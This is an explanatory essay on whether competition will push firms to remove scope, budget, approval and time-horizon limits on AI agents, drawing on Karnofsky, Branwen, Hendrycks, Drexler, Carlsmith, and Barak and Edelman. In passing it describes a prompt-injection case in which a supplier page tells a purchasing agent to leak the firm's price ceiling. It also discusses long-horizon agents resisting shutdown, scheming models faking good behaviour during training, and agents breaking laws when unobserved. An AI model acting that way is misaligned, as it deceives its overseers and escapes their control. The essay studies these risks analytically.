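# Can AI agents stay limited in scope and time horizon when rival firms drop the limits?

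## What scope and horizon limits are, and why rivalry might remove them

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. Most agents today pair a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools that let it search the web, send messages, run code or place orders. An agent is bounded if its developer or deployer has deliberately limited its task, permissions, resources or time horizon. The developer builds the model, and the deployer is the firm that puts the agent to work.

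Many proposals for safer AI include limits of this kind. A common economic objection is that limits put a firm at a disadvantage, so it will lose business to rivals without them, and eventually no firm will keep them. How convincing this is depends a good deal on the limit.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, uses "bounded" more broadly. It defines an agent as bounded, relative to a set of goals, if limits on its knowledge, design, resources or abilities keep it from attaining all those goals perfectly. A pocket calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but bounded with respect to proving theorems. On that definition almost everything is bounded in some respect, including the largest models. The economic objection concerns only the bounds that a firm chose and could remove. Hyland and colleagues also note that a narrow agent need not be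 weak, since it may be excellent within its small region, and this applies to bounds a firm chose as well.

### The limits on one agent

Suppose a firm that makes commercial ovens uses an AI agent to buy parts. It can limit this purchasing agent in at least six ways. The settings below are invented.

| Limit | A tight setting | A loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reads supplier catalogs, sends emails, places orders | Also signs long-term contracts and moves money between accounts |
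| Budget | $20,000 a month for parts and a fixed allowance of computing | Spends whatever it predicts will pay back |
| Approval steps | A manager must agree to any order above $2,000 and any new supplier | The manager gets a monthly summary |
| Run time | Stops when the order goes out, or after two hours | Runs all year |
| Memory between tasks | Starts each order from the purchasing records alone | Keeps its own notes on every negotiation |
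| Goal horizon | Get this month's parts at the lowest delivered price | Keep the cost of parts as low as possible over five years |

Tools, budget and approval steps are scope limits because they restrict what the agent may access or decide. The goal horizon is a horizon limit, which restricts how far ahead the results the agent works for may lie. Run time and memory fall somewhere between the two. They don't set the agent's goal, but an agent that stops after two hours and remembers nothing will have trouble pursuing a distant goal.

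The firm can set each limit separately. It could let the agent run all year on a goal that resets every month, or give it a five-year goal and still require a manager to approve every order. Some limits matter mainly in combination. Hyland and colleagues cite a pattern that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages, and freedom to send messages out. If the purchasing agent has all three, a supplier could hide an instruction in a product page telling it to email back the highest price the oven maker is willing to pay. Removing any one of these permissions prevents this attack. Dropping one limit might therefore take away little of a firm's protection, but it could take away nearly all of it, even if the limit looks minor.

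A horizon limit applies to the results an agent works for, not to the harms it must avoid. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in the report *Scheming AIs* that a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would go off a decade later. Similarly, the oven maker would want an agent with a one-month goal to turn down cheap insulation that will give off poisonous fumes in three years.

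### Why people propose limits

Limits matter for safety because money, computing power, access to accounts and continued operation help with almost any aim, and help more the longer the aim lasts and the more it covers. Suppose the purchasing agent could spend $1,000 on access to another supplier database, which would save $100 a month. If only this month's order counts, the purchase is a waste. If the next five years count, it saves $6,000. The same reasoning applies to staying switched on. An agent whose goal ends with Friday's order loses nothing if someone shuts it down on Saturday, while an agent working to lower costs over five years loses most of what it was working for, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, meaning that a model fakes good behavior during training in order to get power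 later. The goals that motivate scheming extend past the training episode, the period over which training scores the model. A model that cares about nothing after the episode has no use for power that arrives later. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and its strength differs greatly between a goal one year out and a goal with no end date.

### Task length and goal horizon

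The word "horizon" causes confusion here because it has a different meaning in the best-known measure of AI agents' progress. That measure is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. Because it measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, in hours of skilled human work, "task length" is a clearer name.

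METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers. By that standard, a purchasing agent that places routine orders all year is doing many short tasks.

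The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more than tripled each year. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their progress was getting harder to measure. These findings do not directly show what firms will buy. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score, and it expects task lengths to differ between kinds of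 work by several orders of magnitude.

A long task doesn't by itself require a long-term goal. Checking three years of supplier invoices for overcharging might take a bookkeeper a full week, but the goal is met once the list of errors is complete. Deciding to overpay a struggling supplier so that it stays in business takes a minute, but it makes sense only for someone who cares about prices years from now.

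Carlsmith takes this further and argues that an AI with only short-term goals can do work that serves a long-term one. For example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes the next steps and cares only about the reward it gets for each proposal. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to think of them, and the AI is too weak to seize control of the reward, then its best strategy is to propose steps that work, and only the person needs to hold the long-term goal. The oven maker could use a similar setup, with a manager who holds the five-year plan and an agent that gets a new goal each month. This works only if good steps are easier to recognize than to invent. If the AI can talk the person into rewarding bad plans, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, which is a commercial problem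 but not an attempt to take over.

Carlsmith acknowledges several doubts about this method. Some long-term work may be too hard to check, developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term, and the method may not be competitive with training an AI on the long-term goal directly. Longer tasks can also lead to longer-term goals, even though the tasks don't require them. A developer that wants agents to pursue longer projects may train them over longer episodes, and Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term goals in this way makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

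### The argument from competition

The doubt about competitiveness is the one that the economic objection builds on. Written out, the objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent with looser limits earns its deployer more than a bounded agent doing the same work.
2. Rival firms are able to loosen the limits.
3. A firm that does not loosen its own limits loses market share to those rivals, or ends up copying them.
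4. No outside force, such as a law, a court, an insurer or an agreement among firms, stops the loosening.
5. So the limits disappear.

Whether removing a limit makes an agent more profitable probably depends on the limit. Removing an approval step can clearly increase earnings. If a supplier's quote expires in an hour and the manager reads email twice a day, the oven maker misses the discount. Letting an agent keep its memory very likely increases earnings too, since an agent with notes on last year's negotiations can bargain better. The gain from a longer goal horizon is less clear, because a manager with a five-year plan may get most of it from an agent whose goals extend only a month. Carlsmith does expect strong demand for AI that works directly toward goals such as a company's profit a year from now. Any losses the agent causes also have to be subtracted from its earnings. An agent free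 to sign contracts might save 3 percent every month for two years and then commit the firm to buying ten years of steel that it can't use.

Rivals can loosen some limits more easily than others. A deployer can switch off an approval step or raise a budget in an afternoon. The model's own goals are harder for a deployer to change, because they come largely from training, which the developer controls. But a deployer can still write a five-year target into the agent's instructions, and Carlsmith shares the worry that a powerful short-term agent is fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one.

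How much market share a firm loses by keeping its agents limited depends on the industry. If parts make up 40 percent of an oven maker's costs and an agent with looser limits buys them 3 percent cheaper, the saving raises profit by about 23 percent when the oven maker keeps 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. That is enough for a rival to cut prices and take customers. With a profit of 30 cents on the dollar, the same saving raises profit by less than 3 percent, and a firm that keeps its agents limited could ignore it for years.

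People can choose to make the premise about outside forces false, unlike the other premises. For example, a legislature can require an approval step, or an insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks one.

Even if all the premises are true, they most directly support the conclusion that firms will gradually loosen limits in response to rivals, not that the limits will disappear. The loosening can stop partway. The oven maker might raise the approval threshold from $2,000 to $10,000 and find that going to $50,000 saves little time and risks a great deal. For limits to disappear altogether, every step of loosening has to benefit firms.

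People who make this argument often treat three conclusions as one, namely that bounded firms lose, that limits erode, and that the result is dangerous. Any of these can be true without the others. If every oven maker drops its approval steps in the same month, limits have eroded but no firm has lost market share. If a bounded firm loses most of the market but keeps a few customers, such as hospitals, that will pay extra for careful purchasing, some limits survive. Much erosion would also be harmless, as when an agent reorders $50 worth of screws without asking. The danger Carlsmith describes comes from long-term goals, and it grows when the agent also has the money and access to act on them, so which limits go matters more than how many. Evidence that firms are removing approval steps is therefore not yet evidence that they are giving agents lasting goals of their own.

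People respond to this argument in three ways. Some think firms with bounded agents lose, because all four premises are true of the limits that matter. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, defends a version of this view. Others think bounded agents can compete, because firms can get broad results by combining many narrow systems, as in the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services. A third group agrees that looser agents earn more and that rivals would use them, but thinks limits can last if they bind every rival at once, and only then.

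## The view that firms with bounded agents lose

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed AI that takes no actions at all, which is about the strictest limit an AI could have. Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent with a goal, so it was trying to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky thought developers could build a "tool" instead.

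A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives, and the person decides. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and Karnofsky expected the same of much more intelligent software.

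A tool in this sense is the extreme case of a bounded agent, because every action needs approval. If an oven maker used one to buy parts, the tool would rank suppliers and a manager would place each order.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrace others. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, because using it would slow them down. The remedy, in Karnofsky's view, was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. So even the tool proposal relied on outside measures to deal with rivals. Karnofsky also expected people to relax some limits even without rivals. If a tool recommended collecting more data, and its recommendations repeatedly proved sound, people could stop reviewing some of them.

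### Speed and the human step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen answers Karnofsky by arguing that agents are better than tools at both acting and learning. The argument about acting is that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving, and a trader wants profits more than good advice about a price that will change in microseconds. A person also has to act on a tool's answer, and that delay matters more as software gets faster.

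To show this, Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people take a share h of the time, and the rest becomes s times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose each order takes the oven maker ten hours. A buyer spends nine collecting and comparing quotes, and a manager spends one checking the choice, so h is 0.1. An agent then takes over the buyer's work, but the manager still spends an hour on each order.

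| Speed of the agent compared with the buyer | Time per order | Speedup with the manager's check | Speedup if the agent does the check too | Share of the time that the check takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 hours | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2 | 100 | 92% |

The speedup never reaches 10, however fast the agent becomes, because the manager still takes an hour. If people took half the time at the start, the speedup would never reach 2. A rival that also hands the check to its agent is 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast, which is 1.9 in the second row and 10.9 in the third. An approval step that is a small disadvantage today therefore becomes a larger one each time the model improves, even though the step stays the same. Branwen gives high-frequency trading as an example and thinks this pressure helps explain the losses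 of the trading firm Knight Capital, since no such firm could keep many people in the loop and remain profitable.

The formula counts time, which is worth far more in some businesses than in others. A trading program that reacts a thousandth of a second late may miss the trade, while an oven maker usually loses nothing if an order goes out an hour later. The oven maker can also prepare other orders while one waits for the manager.

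The firm can also check fewer orders. If only one order in ten needs approval, the average time with the agent ten times faster than the buyer falls from 1.9 hours to 1.0, and removing the check entirely would only cut it to 0.9. The firm gets nearly all the speed and still has a manager look at its largest orders. With an agent 100 times faster, though, the average is 0.19 hours with the occasional check and 0.09 without, so a rival with no checks is again about twice as fast. A firm in a business where speed decides sales would have to keep narrowing its checks as models improved, while other firms could stop early on.

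Branwen adds that people can make decisions worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. In most businesses, it will be harder to tell when a person's approval has stopped being useful. Chess players find out quickly when their choices lose them games, but a manager who rejects a new supplier may never learn whether that was a mistake.

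People who mostly approve decisions also lose the skill to object to them. Branwen saw signs of this in US drone warfare, where the Air Force struggled to find enough operators and the pressure of work was reducing human control to a formality. A limit can weaken this way even if the written rule doesn't change.

### Learning by choosing what to look at

Branwen puts more weight on the second claim, that agents learn better. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an oven's door seal fails. Testing seals at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests. Testing at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halving the range each time takes ten. In general, the number of tests needed to get the error down to ε grows with 1/ε if the temperatures are random, but only with log(1/ε) if each result guides the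 next choice.

That is a toy problem, and Branwen's other examples show more varied gains. Experiments that shift effort toward the most uncertain cases can be at least 50 percent more efficient. AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it to positions that no human game contained. A robot arm can't learn to grip from records of random movements, because almost none of them end in a successful grip. It has to try a movement, see what happens and improve the next attempt. Programs can also learn to choose how long to compute on a hard question and which parts of the input to focus on.

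The example closest to a horizon limit comes from YouTube. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. YouTube then changed to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, so that recommendations took account of what users would watch later. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The longer horizon helped, although the system still only recommended videos. YouTube also gets feedback from a huge number of users within days. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that long horizons help as much where the future is harder to predict.

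Nearly all of these examples involve freedom over data, computing and training, and none involves freedom to spend money or sign contracts. AlphaGo's moves never affected anything beyond a board. A developer can let a model learn by trial and error in simulations, and the oven maker can then use it with a $20,000 monthly budget and a manager who approves new suppliers. The learning argument is therefore strong against limits on memory, computing and access to data, but weak against approval steps. Some learning does require freedom to spend, though. For example, the only sure way to find out whether a new supplier delivers on time is to order something, so a firm whose agent can freely place small trial orders will learn things about suppliers that a more cautious rival won't.

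Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build, need more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data.

### Whether an agent can ever do worse than a tool

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes what it calls a trivial proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can choose to answer questions and take no other action, so a tool's options are a subset of the agent's. The best option in a set is always at least as good as the best option in any subset. The agent can therefore match the tool by refraining when acting doesn't help, and do better when it does.

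Branwen attaches two conditions to the proof. The agent must have enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and its horizon must be long enough to justify exploration. The second condition makes the proof depend on the time horizon, which is one of the limits in dispute. Exploration costs money now and brings returns later, so an agent with wide permissions and a one-month goal may find few experiments worthwhile. Loosening a scope limit could therefore bring much smaller benefits if the horizon limit stays in place.

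Even with both conditions met, the proof covers only the agent's success at its own goal. The oven maker cares about profit. If its agent's goal is the lowest delivered price, wider permissions help it find lower prices. They also give it more ways to meet that goal while hurting the firm, such as buying from a supplier that is cheap because it is about to go bankrupt. The proof applies to the firm only if the agent's goal closely matches the firm's interests, or if someone catches the cases where it doesn't.

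The proof also assumes that the rest of the world stays the same whatever an agent can do, but suppliers and criminals respond to an agent's powers. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from limited authority. If a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval above $2,000, a supplier that wants a quick sale has a reason to quote $1,990. Wider powers can also attract attacks, since a thief who plants hidden instructions in a web page profits only from agents that can send out data or money. So more options can leave a firm worse off even if its agent always picks the best one available.

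Branwen's conclusion is more careful than the proof. Branwen expects firms to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, but says that laws, fear of rare disasters, or worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop their adoption. Branwen adds that "the pressure will always be there". This falls well short of predicting that limits will disappear, since they can last under constant pressure if something holds them in place.

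### Tools that recommend fewer limits

Some of the pressure could come from a tool's advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most capable one, so for many goals the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan could also be a complicated scheme that has this as a side effect, or people could simply get used to following the tool's advice on everything. One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan that creates such an agent and then stop.

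The word "want" in Armstrong's title makes this sound stranger than it is. If the oven maker asks how to cut its purchasing costs, and approvals do delay orders, an honest answer may include dropping some approvals. The manager can refuse, but the same suggestion will come up whenever someone asks, along with figures for the money saved. There will be no figure for the accident that the approval step prevents if that accident has never happened, which may be the case. Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

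Branwen suspects that Google Maps has already become a "secret agent" that works toward traffic and advertising revenue, though Karnofsky had described it as software that doesn't maximize any quantity. Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase usage, and many drivers follow the directions blindly, which changes the traffic that the software then measures.

### Selection among many agents

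In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, considers a population of agents instead of comparing one agent with one tool. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet them. Firms will give their agents different goals and limits, developers will build new models on old ones or copy a rival's, and the agents that work best will gain more users.

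Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to spread. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught, the two agents behave alike most of the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, only the second agent has that option, so over many such occasions it earns more. This is Branwen's subset argument applied to rules instead of permissions.

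In Hendrycks's account, oversight also weakens. People check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without having to correct it. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year finds it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. The company then gives the agent access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire, so that it can carry out such open-ended jobs. Firms that refuse to loosen control in these ways lose to those that do. Hendrycks calls the agents that win this way "selfish", meaning only that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

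An equation that Hendrycks mentions, named after the geneticist George Price, helps to show what the argument needs. Let z be how tightly a firm limits its agents, from 0 for no limits to 1 for very tight ones, and let w be the factor by which the firm grows in a quarter. Then

(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term on the right is the covariance between growth and limits. It is negative if firms with tighter limits grow more slowly, and the average limit then falls because those firms make up less of the market. The second term averages the changes that firms make to their own limits, Δz, with more weight on the firms that grow faster. It would be negative if firms loosened their limits to copy a rival.

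Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection happens, but not that the covariance is negative. If bad contracts and lawsuits cost firms more than approval steps do, then firms with tighter limits grow faster and selection favors limits. Hendrycks therefore still needs the first premise of the economic objection, that looser agents earn more, and he supports it mainly with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that later overtook such programs are much harder to understand. This history is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is little evidence about whether firms will drop budgets and approval steps, which they can put around an opaque model as easily as around a transparent one.

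Hendrycks thinks only the strength of selection is in doubt, and that it will be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varieties, or if competition between firms or countries is intense. Hendrycks also thinks that regulation and cooperation on an unprecedented scale could remove the pressure, and points to aviation, where a regulator must approve aircraft before they enter service.

### How quickly markets remove firms

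Economists compared market competition to natural selection long before anyone applied the comparison to AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by the profits they actually make, whatever their reasoning or motives. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. So approval steps won't put any oven maker out of business while every oven maker keeps them, but keeping them becomes dangerous once a rival drops them and profits from doing so.

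In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximized their returns, because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more. On this view, a limit that lowers profits can't last without outside funding. Such funding is common in AI's case, since investors often cover a young technology company's losses for years. Their money can sustain a company that keeps a costly limit, but it can also sustain a rival whose reckless agent loses money.

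Alchian also gave luck a large role, borrowing an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance, though their long runs would look like skill.

Luck could lead firms to badly misjudge limits that guard against rare disasters. Suppose that firms without approval steps grow 5 percent more each quarter than firms with them, but each has a 5 percent chance per quarter of making a ruinous mistake. After a year, 81 percent of the looser firms are still in business, and each of these has grown about 22 percent more than a bounded competitor. Including the failures, the looser firms as a group have done about 1 percent worse than the bounded firms. A manager who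 looks at the successful rivals will conclude that approval steps are a waste of money, so dropping them can spread as a practice even if it loses money on average.

Studies of productivity suggest that markets remove weaker firms slowly. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Roughly 60 to 80 percent of a plant's advantage or shortfall carries over to the next year. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but many stay open for years with a handicap far bigger than an approval step for AI agents would cause in most businesses. How long they last depends on how easily customers can switch. In Syverson's work on ready-mixed concrete, which is too heavy and perishable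 to haul far, fewer inefficient plants survived in areas where builders had many plants close by. Many businesses that use AI agents sell online, where customers can switch easily, so the weaker ones may close sooner than weaker factories do.

### Why copying comes before bankruptcy

How quickly a bounded firm loses market share depends on how much faster its rival grows. Suppose a bounded firm and a rival with looser limits each have half of their joint market, and the rival's sales grow by a factor of 1 + g relative to the bounded firm's each quarter. The bounded firm's share falls to 10 percent when the ratio of its sales to the rival's reaches 1 to 9, which takes ln 9 / ln(1 + g) quarters.

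| Rival's growth advantage per quarter | Bounded firm's share after one year | Quarters until its share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 45 |
| 20% | 33% | 12 |
| 50% | 16% | Between 5 and 6 |

With a 5 percent advantage the decline takes more than eleven years, and with a 50 percent advantage it takes less than a year and a half. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts and that the bounded firm does nothing about it, and the second assumption is unlikely over eleven years. The firm's managers would notice the loss of five points of market share in the first year. If they blamed the approval steps, they could switch them off the same week. In Price's equation, the second term, which covers firms changing their own limits, would usually have most of its effect before the first term had changed the average much.

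Alchian expected this, and described imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Hendrycks gives a good example from web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and more reliable browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft itself survived, and adopted Chrome's underlying technology for its current browser, Edge.

Copying a rival that has dropped its limits can be difficult. An oven maker can see a rival's prices but not its approval thresholds, so it may not know what to copy. A limit that the developer trained into the model is harder to remove than a setting. A firm may also have promised its customers that a person approves every order. However, software vendors sell the same agents to many competing firms and have a strong incentive to tell the slower ones which features the faster ones have switched on. When deployers can change a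 limit in their settings, they will usually copy their rivals well before they go bankrupt. Competition does then put pressure on bounded firms, as the view holds, but the typical firm would respond by dropping the limit and would stay in business. A lack of failed bounded firms would therefore not be evidence that firms are keeping their limits.

### What experts expect from competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method: the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, and could revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts gave competition an average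 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The study defined competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts' ratings therefore bear on limits that developers build into their models, and only indirectly on limits that deployers set, such as an oven maker's approval steps. Karnofsky has since joined one of the competing developers, Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky said that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

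The severity score also came only from experts who had chosen to rate that risk as part of their expertise. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that the probabilities summarize beliefs and aren't measured frequencies.

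The experts thought the pressure could be resisted. When they assumed that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 percent to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. The drop may be large partly because the estimate started high, and each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be because the scenario did not specify them.

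## The view that bounded agents can compete

People who think bounded agents can compete mostly dispute the first premise of the economic objection, that an agent with looser limits earns its deployer more. They agree that firms want broad results over many years, but think a firm can get them from many limited systems, with people choosing the long-term direction.

### Services instead of a general agent

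In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some kind of task on request. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which receives a text, produces a translation and stops. It could know more about psychology, history or chemistry than any person, which would improve its translations, but it would use that knowledge only on the text at hand. Trying to acquire money or avoid shutdown would make it a worse translator.

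No fixed set of services could replace a general agent, since customers keep asking for new things. Drexler therefore includes a service that develops new ones. This work involves interpreting the customer's request, suggesting a design, building it, testing it and improving it in use, and AI systems can gradually take over these steps. Another service coordinates the rest, so the customer deals with a single interface. An oven maker that starts importing parts could ask for a customs service and run it alongside the services it already uses to find suppliers and compare quotes. Drexler concludes that such a collection could do anything useful that a general, self-improving agent could do, which leaves firms little reason to build the riskier agent.

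That conclusion is about what the collection can do, but competition also depends on what it costs, and two of Drexler's other arguments bear on this. The first is that developers can separate learning from use. A maker of self-driving cars can pool its whole fleet's experience, millions of miles a day, train a better system on it and send every car the same fixed version. This answers part of Branwen's claim that agents learn better, because the developer does the learning and each deployed agent keeps its limits. It works well for knowledge that many customers share, but less well for knowledge specific to one firm, such as what a supplier told an oven maker last year, which the oven maker may not want to give to a vendor that also serves its rivals.

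Drexler also argues that pressure for efficiency narrows a system, because developers who tune it hard for one task tend to cut the computing it uses and focus its abilities on that task. Competition would then favor tightly focused systems, whereas Hendrycks expects it to favor weakly constrained ones. Both could be right about different limits. Firms have a reason to trim computing because it costs money every hour, but efficiency gives them no reason to remove an agent's permission to sign contracts, which costs nothing until something goes wrong.

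Drexler partly agrees with Branwen about speed. In missile guidance and financial trading, a side that keeps people in control of each action may lose, and Drexler expects AI to take over such "tactical" decisions. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them, by gut feeling if time is short. People can also approve in advance a plan that allows very fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does. Drexler thinks senior managers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out, and that their firms will lose little as a result.

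If this is right, firms will first drop approval steps on fast, repetitive decisions, and will be slowest to give agents long-term goals of their own. But a series of tactical decisions can set a firm's strategy. If an agent picks the cheapest supplier for every order, after two years the oven maker may depend on a single factory abroad, although no manager chose that strategy. Drexler also accepts that competition may favor systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, in which case a manager who picks from a menu of options has less control than it seems.

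Drexler claims only that commerce adds little to the pressure to build general agents. He still thinks someone probably will build them unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and he sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Human organizations that use AI services would also go on seeking money and power, even if the services themselves did not.

### One model for many services

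When Drexler was writing, separate systems translated text, recognized images and transcribed speech, and he took this division of labor as a sign of how AI would develop. Developers have since found that a single large model, trained on an enormous mixture of text, can do many jobs, including translating, writing code and answering legal questions, often better than a system built for one of them. Critics see this as strong evidence against Drexler's view. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observed in 2022 that language models mix many kinds of knowledge, much as a human worker does. Someone who writes software for a website needs to understand code, servers and users, and the job can't be split cleanly among three specialists who each understand one of them.

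The criticism is convincing against specialized models, but it matters less when a general model is given a specialized job. Drexler already held that a system with broad knowledge can do a narrow task, such as translation. An oven maker can assign six jobs to six copies of one general model, each with its own tools, budget and instructions. Each copy is a bounded agent, even though the model could do all six jobs.

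Barak gave a related answer to Branwen's essay. In Barak's view, most of the work goes into training a model to predict text, which gives it no aims of its own, and a small addition then turns it into a chatbot or an agent. Barak estimated that training to predict text took 99.9 percent of the computing for models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Developers have since put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, so the addition is no longer so small.

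General models do make limits easier to remove. A system that can only translate stays bounded whatever rival firms do, because loosening its limits would mean building a different system. But if only instructions and permissions confine a general model to translation, the deployer can change them and have it negotiating contracts the same day. The second premise of the economic objection, that rivals can loosen limits, is therefore truer now than it would have been in the world Drexler described.

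### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* addresses the horizon limit directly. They call an AI short-term if its goals are like winning a chess game, designing a bridge to a given budget, or picking stocks today for the best return next week. Maximizing a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal. A short-term AI can act without anyone's approval, for instance by driving a car or placing trades, so the category is much wider than Karnofsky's tools.

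Barak and Edelman question a claim they call Hypothesis 2, that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." If that is true, a company that restricted itself to short-term AI would be at a severe competitive disadvantage. To test the claim, they imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human engineers, but they see little or no advantage in the AI chief executive.

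Barak and Edelman's main reason for thinking bounded agents can compete is that large systems with many people in them are close to chaotic, so small errors in what someone knows today grow into large errors in their predictions. Suppose an error doubles every month, and a forecast is useless once the error is as large as the quantity being predicted. If the error starts at a fraction ε of that quantity, the forecast lasts log₂(1/ε) months. Someone who starts with an error of 1 percent can forecast 6.6 months ahead, and someone whose starting error is a thousand times smaller can forecast 16.6 months ahead. The second forecaster has a large advantage in a one-year contest, but not in a plan that depends on conditions in year five, which neither can predict. Barak and Edelman give the example of weather forecasting, where heavy computation beats simple methods for days or weeks but not beyond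 that.

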